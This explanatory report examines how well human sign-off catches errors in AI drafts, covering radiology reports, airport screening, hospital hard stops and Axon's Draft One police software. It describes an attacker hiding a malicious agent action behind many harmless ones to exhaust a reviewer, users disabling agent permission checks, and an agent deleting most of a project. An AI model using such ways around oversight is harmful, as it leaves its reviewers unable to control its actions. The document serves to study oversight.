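Requiring reviewers to record their own reading before seeing the AI draft can take as much time as the draft saves. At Northwestern, drafts saved an average of 29 seconds per study, so a first reading that adds half a minute cancels the gain. A form listing three or four dangerous findings would take less time, but it would protect only against mistakes about those findings. Reviewers could also learn to fill it with "absent" as quickly as they click to sign off. A sensible compromise might be to require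 a first opinion on a random tenth of studies and on those where a missed finding would do the most harm.

An enforced wait is easier to build but weaker. A ten-second wait gives the reviewer time to look at the images if they are on the screen and the draft is hidden, but if the draft is already visible, it has ten more seconds to influence her.

### How jurors judged a radiologist who read twice

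A recorded first reading may also protect the radiologist in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors a written case about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

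Half of the jurors, chosen at random, read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that he had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the first group, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, but the counts work out to about 41%.

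The experiment measured perceived liability, not accuracy. The researchers had the radiologist miss the same bleed in both stories, so the result can't show whether a first reading would have helped him find it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. That case matters most for automation bias. Real jurors would also hear from lawyers and expert witnesses, and deliberate together before deciding.

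The log could even count against the radiologist. If she first enters "small left pneumothorax" and then signs a draft that reports no pneumothorax, the log will show that she had the right answer and dropped it. The experiment did not test a version like this.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because anyone who disagrees and turns out to be wrong will have that disagreement used against them. A workflow that makes disagreement less risky in court could make radiologists more willing to overrule a bad draft, though nobody has shown that it does.

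### A second reviewer who starts fresh

If one person's first opinion helps, two independent ones should help more. Breast screening programmes have long used double reading, in which two radiologists interpret the same mammogram and a further step, called arbitration, settles any disagreement. If each reviewer misses a share $q$ of faulty drafts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

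$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q).$$

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of faulty drafts let 9% through if their misses are unrelated, but a correlation of 0.5 raises this to 19.5%. Hiding both the AI's draft and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer should lower the correlation.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that screening programmes differ substantially in how they arbitrate and in what readers may see of each other's work. In the study, second readers reviewed mammograms from 220 women. They always saw the first reader's marks, and for half of the cases they also learned whether that reader was a person or an AI. Since nobody read without the marks, the study can't show how much hiding them would have helped.

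A second full reading of sixty reports takes another two hours and forty minutes at the Northwestern pace. To save time, a department can use AI as one of the two readers. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, an AI and a person separately read photographs of the back of the eye, and specialists resolved the disagreements. This required substantially less human reading than using two people, and performance was comparable in some settings. The arrangement is similar to asking a radiologist for her opinion before she sees the draft. It fails if she reads the AI's report first, because her reading is then no longer fully independent.

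*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that organisations rotate the people who oversee AI agents, to protect their attention, and preserve the skills that reviewers lose when a machine does most of the work. It is a position paper and doesn't test its recommendations. For radiologists, regular sessions without AI drafts would serve both purposes, and the only loss would be the time that the drafts save.

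### When a hard stop delays treatment

A radiologist who takes longer over a report keeps the emergency physician waiting. A trial of drug orders at two Philadelphia hospitals, published by Brian Strom and colleagues in 2010, provides the clearest evidence of how an effective stop can affect patients.

Patients who take the anti-clotting drug warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, are much more likely to bleed. Doctors tended to ignore ordinary alerts about the combination, so researchers built what Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to this stop or to the existing procedure, which relied on pharmacists.

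With the stop, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% without it. But four patients in the group with the stop went without a drug they needed, two without warfarin and two without the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's review board ended the trial after six months.

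Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". The trial was too short to show how many bleeds the stop prevented, so it is unknown whether the stop did more good than harm.

The stop fired 194 times, and 111 of those orders (57.2%) were abandoned. At the other group's rate, about 26 would have been abandoned, so the stop prevented roughly 85 orders, with one known delay for every 21 prevented. The trial counted each abandoned order as a success, including those for patients who needed the drug. A hospital would make the same mistake if it judged its sign-off only by how many drafts radiologists corrected or rejected.

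Strom noted the irony that the review board had at first refused the study because the stop seemed so obviously better that denying it to half of the clinicians would be unethical. Afterwards the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist phone the prescriber. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes with good reason.

The trial is not typical. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research on alerts that either prevent an action or require a third party to override them. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that most of the 32 articles reviewed found some improvement, for instance fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Four studies compared hard stops with alerts that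 clinicians could override by giving a reason, and three of them favoured the hard stop. None of the four compared how often patients were harmed under each type of alert.

A hold on a report differs from a block on a drug order because the hospital intends to release the report and somebody is supposed to be reading it. The danger is greatest when nobody reads it. An emergency release with its own log handles the rare urgent case, but it won't offset the delay from a measure that adds a minute to every report in an understaffed department.

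### Why people defeat interlocks

People who find a stop too slow look for a way around it. In hospitals, these workarounds may corrupt the record as well as remove the protection. According to TechTarget, three of the ten studies in the review that looked at users' experience found that clinicians accepted hard stops poorly. Doctors avoided a note template that required one particular entry. Researchers suspected that staff at another hospital were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered a stop. Many of those who had to complete a pain assessment took the fastest way through it, even when the result was inaccurate and contradictory. The studies that found better acceptance attributed it to involving users, redesigning repeatedly and responding quickly to complaints.

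Factories have the same trouble with physical guards. HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006) that companies had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. The estimate is old and comes from questionnaires rather than inspections, but it is far too high for a few reckless workers to explain.

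ISO 14119 describes how designers can reduce the motive to defeat an interlock. The interlock should interfere with the work as little as possible. The standard also includes a method for assessing what a worker would gain by bypassing the guard during each task on a machine, such as setting up, cleaning or clearing a jam. The worker might finish sooner, see the workpiece better or avoid an interruption. If the job is impossible with the guard closed, the designer should expect people to bypass it and should provide a safe way to do that job.

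Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, its AI coding agent, had written a rule that approves some commands in advance rather than at a prompt. Nearly all of these people had a very broad rule. Of all active users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs that can run almost any code, which has much the same effect. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

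Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. This figure includes both people who did so once, for a harmless command, and people who work without checks every day. Even so, a prompt that more than half of users have partly disabled can't count as an interlock, however well it works for the others.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents that damaged or leaked users' files or had flaws that could let this happen. Problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. Some reports belong in both groups. Models (168 reports) and the software around them (218) were more frequent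 causes. The collection can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong.

The reports are more useful for explaining why people switch protection off. Some faced hundreds of prompts in a session, or commands so hard to interpret that reading them seemed pointless. For others, the protection blocked legitimate work. One person turned off a safeguard against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People who need an exception for one task tend to remove the protection for all tasks, and then have little reason to restore it.

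A hospital can review its own reporting tasks in the way ISO suggests. A radiologist who has to repeat the whole sign-off to correct a misspelt name will be tempted to leave the mistake, so the department can add a quick procedure for corrections that don't touch the findings. If she has to wait ten seconds on each of forty normal follow-up X-rays, she will use the time to answer messages. The department can instead require the wait only for studies where a miss would be dangerous. And if the only way to get an urgent report out at night is to borrow a colleague's signing device, somebody will eventually borrow it. The department can fix that by paying for another radiologist at night.

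## Working out and testing what a sign-off catches

Another radiologist costs money, and so does every minute that a safeguard adds to a report. To decide whether either is worth paying for, a hospital has to estimate how many faulty reports get past the reviewer now. If $N$ is the number of drafts a day, $e$ the share that are faulty and $c$ the reviewer's catch rate, the number of faulty reports released each day is

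$$F = N \times e \times (1 - c).$$

As an illustration, suppose a department receives 200 drafts a day and eight of them (4%) are faulty. A reviewer who catches 60% of the faulty drafts lets 3.2 through each day. A reviewer who catches 14%, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, lets 6.9 through. Over a year, the first reviewer misses roughly 1,170 faulty reports and the second roughly 2,510.

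At three minutes per report, 200 reports take ten hours, which is longer than a normal shift. A department that assigns them all to one radiologist in a shift is forcing her to rush.

A second reviewer who also catches 60%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, reduces the number of faulty reports released to $200 \times 0.04 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 1.3$ a day. If both reviewers make exactly the same mistakes, the number stays at 3.2. The second reading also catches fewer faulty reports per hour. The first ten hours of work stop 4.8, or about one every two hours, while the next ten stop at most 1.9 more, or one every five hours.

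### When more holds catch fewer errors

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but it may fall as the reviewer's workload grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for AI coding agents. Software called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a person. If $\ell$ is the number of requests that person has handled so far, the chance that she judges the next one correctly is

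$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big).$$

$C$ is her capacity. When $C = 25$, she makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, is 60% reliable by the 45th, and remains 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never asks about it or because the tired reviewer approves it. If $D$ is the number of dangerous actions and $M$ the number that the guard lets run, then

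$$\text{share let through} = \frac{1}{D}\Big(M + \sum_i \big(1 - r(\ell_i)\big)\Big),$$

where the sum covers the dangerous actions that reach the reviewer. A lower threshold reduces $M$ but adds requests, which makes every later judgement less reliable.

Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, deliberately choosing many hard cases. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. The last two groups count as dangerous. Simple rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the others. Turan then simulated reviewers with three different capacities:

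| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In the simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who hides a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones gets it approved 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs roughly 100 harmless actions before this begins to work.

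Turan states clearly that this is a simulation, not a study of people. The result follows from the assumed shape of the fatigue curve. Without fatigue, the penalties Turan assigns to each kind of mistake favour sending almost everything to the reviewer. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers after a break.

Real fatigue may set in much more gradually than it does for Turan's reviewer, who loses two percentage points with every request beyond her capacity. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate under a high workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but little is known about how their performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage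 Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

A hospital that requires sign-off can't ask for review less often, as the model implies it should, because any draft it doesn't hold goes out unread. But it can limit how many drafts each person reviews. If Turan's curve applied to reports, with a capacity of 50, one radiologist reviewing all 200 drafts would release about 4.2 of the eight faulty ones, assuming they were evenly spread through the day. Four radiologists reviewing 50 drafts each would release none, for the same ten hours of reading in total. No real team would do that well, but the comparison shows why splitting the work could matter.

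### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

A department can't calculate the catch rate from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewer missed. It can estimate the rate with seeded errors, for example by changing "Small left pneumothorax" to "No pneumothorax" in a few held drafts and counting how often the radiologist corrects it.

The release service must prevent any report with a seeded error from being released. Before it shows the altered draft to the radiologist, it stores the original and marks the altered version as unreleasable. After she signs or corrects the altered draft, the service reveals the seeded error, restores the original and asks for a new sign-off. Her signature on the altered text can't release the original, because the two have different hashes. The emergency release function must also use the original, or a physician who opens a held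 draft at night may act on the seeded error.

Suppose radiologists catch 18 of 30 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41% to 77%. In the department with eight faulty drafts a day, that means between 1.8 and 4.7 faulty reports released. The number of seeded errors needed for a margin of $d$ either way is approximately

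$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times c(1-c)}{d^2}.$$

Measuring a catch rate of 60% with a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 370 seeded drafts. If the department seeds four drafts a day, it will have its first 30 results in just over a week and all 370 after three months.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long tested screeners this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was added. If it was, she has to inspect the bag again without the added image.

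In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the false items also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing nearly half again as high for each standard deviation increase in the false-item score.

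The scores were better at ranking screeners than at predicting how many real threats they would find. In the covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, a smaller share than they found of the false ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who finds 90% of the false items to find 90% of real threats.

Judging individuals also takes a lot of data. About 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. For scores with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 events. If four radiologists share four seeded drafts a day, each will need 214 working days to see that many, and the hospital may well have updated its drafting model by then. Seeded errors are therefore practical for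 testing a department, but using them to rank its staff would be slow and unfair.

Average scores at the airport rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, but they may also have learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10% of these images each year. If a department reused the same 30 errors, its staff would probably start to recognise them within weeks.

Some airports insert a prepared image of a bag instead of altering the image of a real passenger's bag. Staff can check beforehand that the prepared image looks realistic, and can include harmless bags to measure false alarms. A hospital could do the same with old, anonymised cases. No patient would be waiting for the report, so a planted error could not affect anyone's treatment, although the radiologist would still spend time on a study that needed no report.

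### Obvious errors give flattering results

A planted error measures the catch rate only for errors of similar difficulty. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images containing false threats. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers found that 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener can spot these without the careful search that a hidden bomb would require. Screeners at that airport found 88% of false threats on average.

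In Buser and colleagues' analysis of the covert tests, the odds that screeners found an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest. At that ratio, screeners who found 90% of the items in the simplest tests would find only about 52% in the most complex.

An absurd sentence in a report, like those that the police-report software Draft One can plant, may show whether anyone read the text. It says little about whether a radiologist would notice a missing rib fracture. Suppose a fifth of a department's real faults are obvious and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other four-fifths are subtle and reviewers catch 30%. The overall catch rate is

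$$c = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 42\%.$$

A test that used only obvious errors would show a 90% catch rate. The department would then expect to release 0.8 faulty reports a day but would actually release 4.6.

To choose realistic errors, the department needs to know which faults its drafts contain, including those that reviewers miss. It can copy mistakes from past corrections and addenda, but subtle ones may never have been found. A better method is to have other radiologists reread the images for a random sample of released reports, without seeing the draft or the signed text. If 3.2 of every 200 released reports are faulty, a sample of 500 will take 25 hours to reread and contain only about eight faults.

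Even then, readers may disagree about what counts as a fault. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions in the roles of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Agreement between the three sets of labels was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the least cautious role and 45 in the most cautious. Human radiologists might agree more or less than this, but a department should define a faulty report before it starts counting them.

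### Why people miss rare errors

Better drafts should mean fewer faulty reports, but the gain may be smaller than the formula suggests. If the share of faulty drafts falls from 4% to 1% and the catch rate stays at 60%, the number of faulty reports released falls from 3.2 to 0.8 a day. If the catch rate drops to 30% because reviewers have stopped expecting errors, the number released is 1.4 a day.

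Laboratory experiments give good reason to expect some drop. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes one by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, even trained radiologists and airport security officers miss more targets when targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note that real targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

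Researchers have proposed three explanations. People may stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. They may demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. Or their eyes may be drawn less to the features a target would have. A radiologist with a clean-looking draft might therefore check less of the lung, dismiss a faint line, or never look at the line.

Seeded errors can counteract the low-prevalence effect, which makes them awkward to use as a measurement. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of ordinary trials. They found more of the targets in the ordinary trials when the researchers added 50 trials with known targets to a block of 250, either spread out or grouped together. They also searched for 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76 before deciding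 there was no target. Feedback alone did not explain the benefit, which seems to have come from people's impression that targets were more common.

A department that seeds errors for a month and then stops has measured how its reviewers perform while they expect seeded errors, and their catch rate may be lower afterwards. If 200 drafts contain two real faults, adding four seeded ones triples the number of faulty drafts that reviewers see, so the test may change their behaviour considerably.

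The kind of seeded error matters too. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. Eye tracking showed that people's attention shifted towards shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, but they did not inspect more shapes overall. If every seeded error swaps "left" and "right", radiologists may get better at checking sides but no better at noticing a missing nodule. Buser and colleagues describe another risk, that airport screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no false threat. A radiologist who finds the planted error might similarly relax before she reads the restored draft.

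Seeding has mixed support as a remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But a department can't learn its catch rate from double screening alone, so seeding may be worth doing even if it improves nobody's performance.

### Review time, edits and rejections

Reporting software already records how long each draft was open and what the reviewer changed. Using these records takes less work than seeding drafts with errors and puts no false text in front of anyone, but the records are much weaker evidence of what a sign-off catches.

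| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the report | Whether a slow reviewer was reading |
| Edit rate | Whether the reviewer changes the text | Whether the changes correct faults or only wording |
| Rejection rate | Whether the reviewer ever refuses a draft | Whether those drafts were the faulty ones |
| Images opened | Whether the reviewer had the evidence on screen | Whether she interpreted it correctly |

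The rejection rate is especially easy to misread. In the department with eight faulty drafts among 200, a perfect reviewer rejects those eight, or 4%. Someone who rejects eight drafts at random has the same rate but stops only 0.3 faulty drafts on average. If the rate falls from 4% to 2%, the drafts could have improved or the reviewer could have stopped checking. Better drafts are the likelier explanation if the reviewer still catches the same share of seeded errors.

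Edits are more informative if the department separates changes of meaning from changes of style. Changing "No pneumothorax" to "Small left pneumothorax" corrects a finding, but a radiologist can change "is seen" to "is present" without looking at the image.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how reviewers behave over time. A reviewer's attention may be slipping if she spends less time per approval while her approval rate stays the same, takes no longer over complicated cases, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that it is subject to Goodhart's law, because people who know their target will aim for the number. If a hospital requires two minutes per report, radiologists can leave each one open for two minutes while they do something else.

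*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying AI agents by what their human reviewers actually do. One of its five tiers of autonomy is for agents that need a person's approval for every material action. To place an agent in that tier, a bank would need logs showing that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject the agent's proposals. If the logs show consistent reflexive approval, the agent belongs in a more autonomous tier, even if its settings require approval. The paper also suggests periodically injecting incorrect proposals, which the system would intercept before they took effect, to measure how often reviewers catch them. The paper is a working draft and reports no trial of the scheme, but the principle suits hospitals too. If a department's radiologists approve every report in four seconds, the department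 should assess its drafting AI as if nobody reviewed the reports.

### What regulators accept as real review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard the output.

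It also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and set two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives law enforcement, recruitment and the administration of justice as examples.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

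Whether a drafting tool is high-risk depends on its classification. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Data protection law distinguishes real review from token review. Under guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, and the European Data Protection Board, reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and must be actively involved. When someone challenges an automated decision, the Board's guidance, which the ICO quotes, requires a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" to thoroughly assess all the relevant data.

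Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). This rule took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the UK's Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, now contains the same test. If a review is only a token one, the organisation has to follow the rules for automated decisions, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it, but the decision isn't automatically unlawful.

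ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to recruitment. In its case study, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager can see every applicant's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button for each. Most of the employers it spoke to had believed their tools only supported human decisions.

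ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance issued for consultation, applies the test to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The test may therefore not apply to an X-ray report that a physician weighs together with other evidence. But the case study has a parallel in radiology, where a radiologist may read abnormal drafts carefully and only glance at normal ones. Her average review time would hide the difference. A department that wants to show real review should measure the two groups separately and seed errors in both.

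Human involvement can be meaningful even when it catches few of the AI's errors. The breast-screening readers studied by Taib and colleagues typically overlooked most of the cancers that the AI had missed, yet a regulator would probably have accepted their involvement as meaningful, because they examined the mammograms themselves and were free to disagree with the AI.

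## AI-drafted police reports as a case of sign-off in use

Police officers in the United States already sign AI-drafted reports under several of these measures at once, including compulsory edits and planted errors. They use Draft One, a program that the body-camera maker Axon launched in April 2024 to turn audio of an encounter into a written account. By July 2026, about 600 US police departments were using it and it had contributed to 600,000 reports, according to company figures in DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*.

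The civil-liberties group ACLU (2024) points out in a white paper that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025) writes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that these reports can influence pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. An officer who signs an AI-drafted report usually has an advantage over a radiologist, because he was at the scene and can compare the draft with his memory.

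### From recording to submission

Suppose an officer takes a report of a bicycle stolen from a porch. The owner tells him she didn't see the thief's face. He notices that someone has cut the lock but doesn't say so aloud.

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in March, an officer can generate a draft five minutes after they stop recording. The officer selects the recording and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether they made an arrest. They can then dictate or type extra details. The software writes the draft from a transcript of the audio, not from the video, so a visual detail such as a cut lock will be missing unless the officer mentions it. Where the transcript lacks information the draft needs, the software leaves a placeholder in brackets that begins with "INSERT".

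The officer first sees a preview. If he accepts it as a starting point, the text moves into an editor, where he can check it against the transcript and correct it. He then types his name under a statement that he has reviewed the report in detail, believes it matches his recollection and is willing to testify to its accuracy.

If the officer's department uses Axon Records, the company's own records system, he submits the report there and it goes to a supervisor for review. Otherwise he copies the text and pastes it into the department's records system.

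### Which controls a department can switch off

| Control | Fixed or optional | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Fixed | Blocks submission while any placeholder remains |
| Typed name | Fixed, though the department can reword the statement | Blocks submission, or copying of the whole draft, until the officer types his name |
| Absurd sentences | Optional | Blocks submission and copying until the officer removes them |
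| Minimum change | Optional | Blocks submission and copying, or only advises, if the officer has changed too little |
| Limits by type of incident | Adjustable | Refuses to draft reports on felonies or arrests unless the department allows it |

The placeholder check looks only for leftover placeholders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that investigated Draft One in July 2025, notes that officers can quickly delete them. If the officer deletes a placeholder for damage to the lock, the report can pass the check without mentioning the lock. Placeholders also mark only missing information. If the draft wrongly states that the owner saw the thief's face, nothing draws the officer's attention to that sentence.

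The absurd sentences that Draft One inserts are a crude kind of seeded error, too obvious to show whether an officer would catch a subtle mistake. One of Axon's examples describes a spy network as "a group of highly trained squirrels". The software adds the sentences after the preview, so an officer who reads only the preview won't see them. Phoenix, Arizona, is testing Draft One until 31 December, and a city councilwoman says in ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) that every draft contains a planted error. The audit entries listed in Axon's guide do not include failed attempts to submit, so a department can't use them to count how many officers missed an inserted sentence at first. Phoenix plans to track measures including overtime, response times and time spent on reports, but ABC15 lists no measure of accuracy.

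The limits by incident type depend on what the officer enters. If he enters an arrest and the software blocks the draft, he can change the entry to "no arrest" and try again. The audit trail records the change, which may deter him but doesn't prevent him from making it.

### Why an edit quota measures typing

A department can set a minimum change of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the draft's words. It also chooses whether the software blocks reports that fall below that threshold or displays a recommendation and lets the officer submit anyway.

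Axon counts changes by these rules:

- Deleting words counts.
- Moving words counts, even if the wording stays the same.
- New text in place of a placeholder counts, but deleting the placeholder does not.
- Removing a planted error does not count.

A standard draft has 300 to 500 words. In a 400-word draft, a 10% quota requires the officer to change 40 words. Correcting "saw" to "did not see" in the sentence about the thief's face changes about three words, less than 1% of the draft. He can meet the quota without touching that sentence by filling three placeholders with 14 words each or deleting an accurate paragraph. A 40% quota requires him to change 160 words even if the whole draft is correct, and each unnecessary change could introduce a mistake.

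Real errors can be just as small. Fradella and White (2026) describe an Australian test on a past case in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*. Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage she said there had been no threats. The reviewing officer caught the error, which a few words would have corrected.

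Research from another field shows that people can edit a draft heavily and still leave such errors in. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI drafts of audio descriptions, which tell blind people what a video shows. In one draft, the instruction was to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees, but the video showed 90. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. Most editors of another draft restored a conspicuously missing instruction, but some edits introduced new problems. Police officers have more training and more at stake, so the exact rates may not carry over.

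### Inside Axon's records system and outside it

Draft One does better on the five-part interlock test when officers submit their reports in Axon Records than when they copy the text elsewhere.

| Requirement | Submission in Axon Records | Copying into another system |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every exit | Yes, for the normal route | No |
| AI cannot alter it | Apparently, since the AI only supplies text | Apparently, for Axon's part |
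| Failure keeps the hold | Not reliably, given a past fault | Depends on the other system too |
| Approval from outside the AI | Yes, unless an AI agent can use the officer's session | The other system may never receive it |
| People can check it | Only the settings and logs | Only the settings and logs, plus whatever the other system offers |

In Axon Records, the program that checks for placeholders and a typed name also controls submission. An officer who leaves a placeholder in a report can't send it to a supervisor by the normal route. This is close to a process-level interlock, and the drafting model has no evident way around it. However, EFF found that Axon had told a Colorado police department about a fault that let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions. In those cases the mechanism did not fail closed. Departments also can't inspect Axon's code for similar faults.

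The typed name is weaker than a digital signature. It records that somebody typed the officer's name in the officer's session, and the audit trail keeps the wording of the statement. The guide describes no hash or other link between the name and the exact text, so a department needs another way to prove that nobody has altered the report since sign-off.

When police use a records system other than Axon's, Axon controls only the "copy" button. The officer pastes the report into an ordinary text box, which accepts an AI draft, his own writing or a mixture, and can't distinguish text that passed Axon's checks from text that didn't. He can also change the text after pasting it, when his acknowledgement has already been logged. Axon lets him copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of no more than 250 characters, before he has to enter his name.

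The department can restore the hold only in the system that receives the text. That system could require its own sign-off on the final version and keep the report from prosecutors until a supervisor approves it. Axon's safeguards would then only help the officer review the draft.

### Missing drafts and thin logs

At the time of EFF's investigation, Draft One did not keep the original draft after an officer copied the text and closed the window, so nobody could establish which sentences came from the AI. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, reasoning that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a typed report.

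EFF answered that a word-processor draft has one author, while a Draft One report combines text from Axon's software with the officer's changes. EFF has the better argument for judging a sign-off, because nobody can tell what a reviewer corrected without both the text the reviewer received and the text they signed.

The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that they couldn't produce a list of reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a four-month period, but only because each contained a printed disclosure that staff could search for. Axon, which makes Draft One, was tracking which reports used it.

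Axon has since changed some of this. Its current guide describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers. It also describes an option to save the AI's unedited draft, but none of the officer's intermediate versions. Axon planned to release this option for US police in December 2025 in response to new laws. It is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies.

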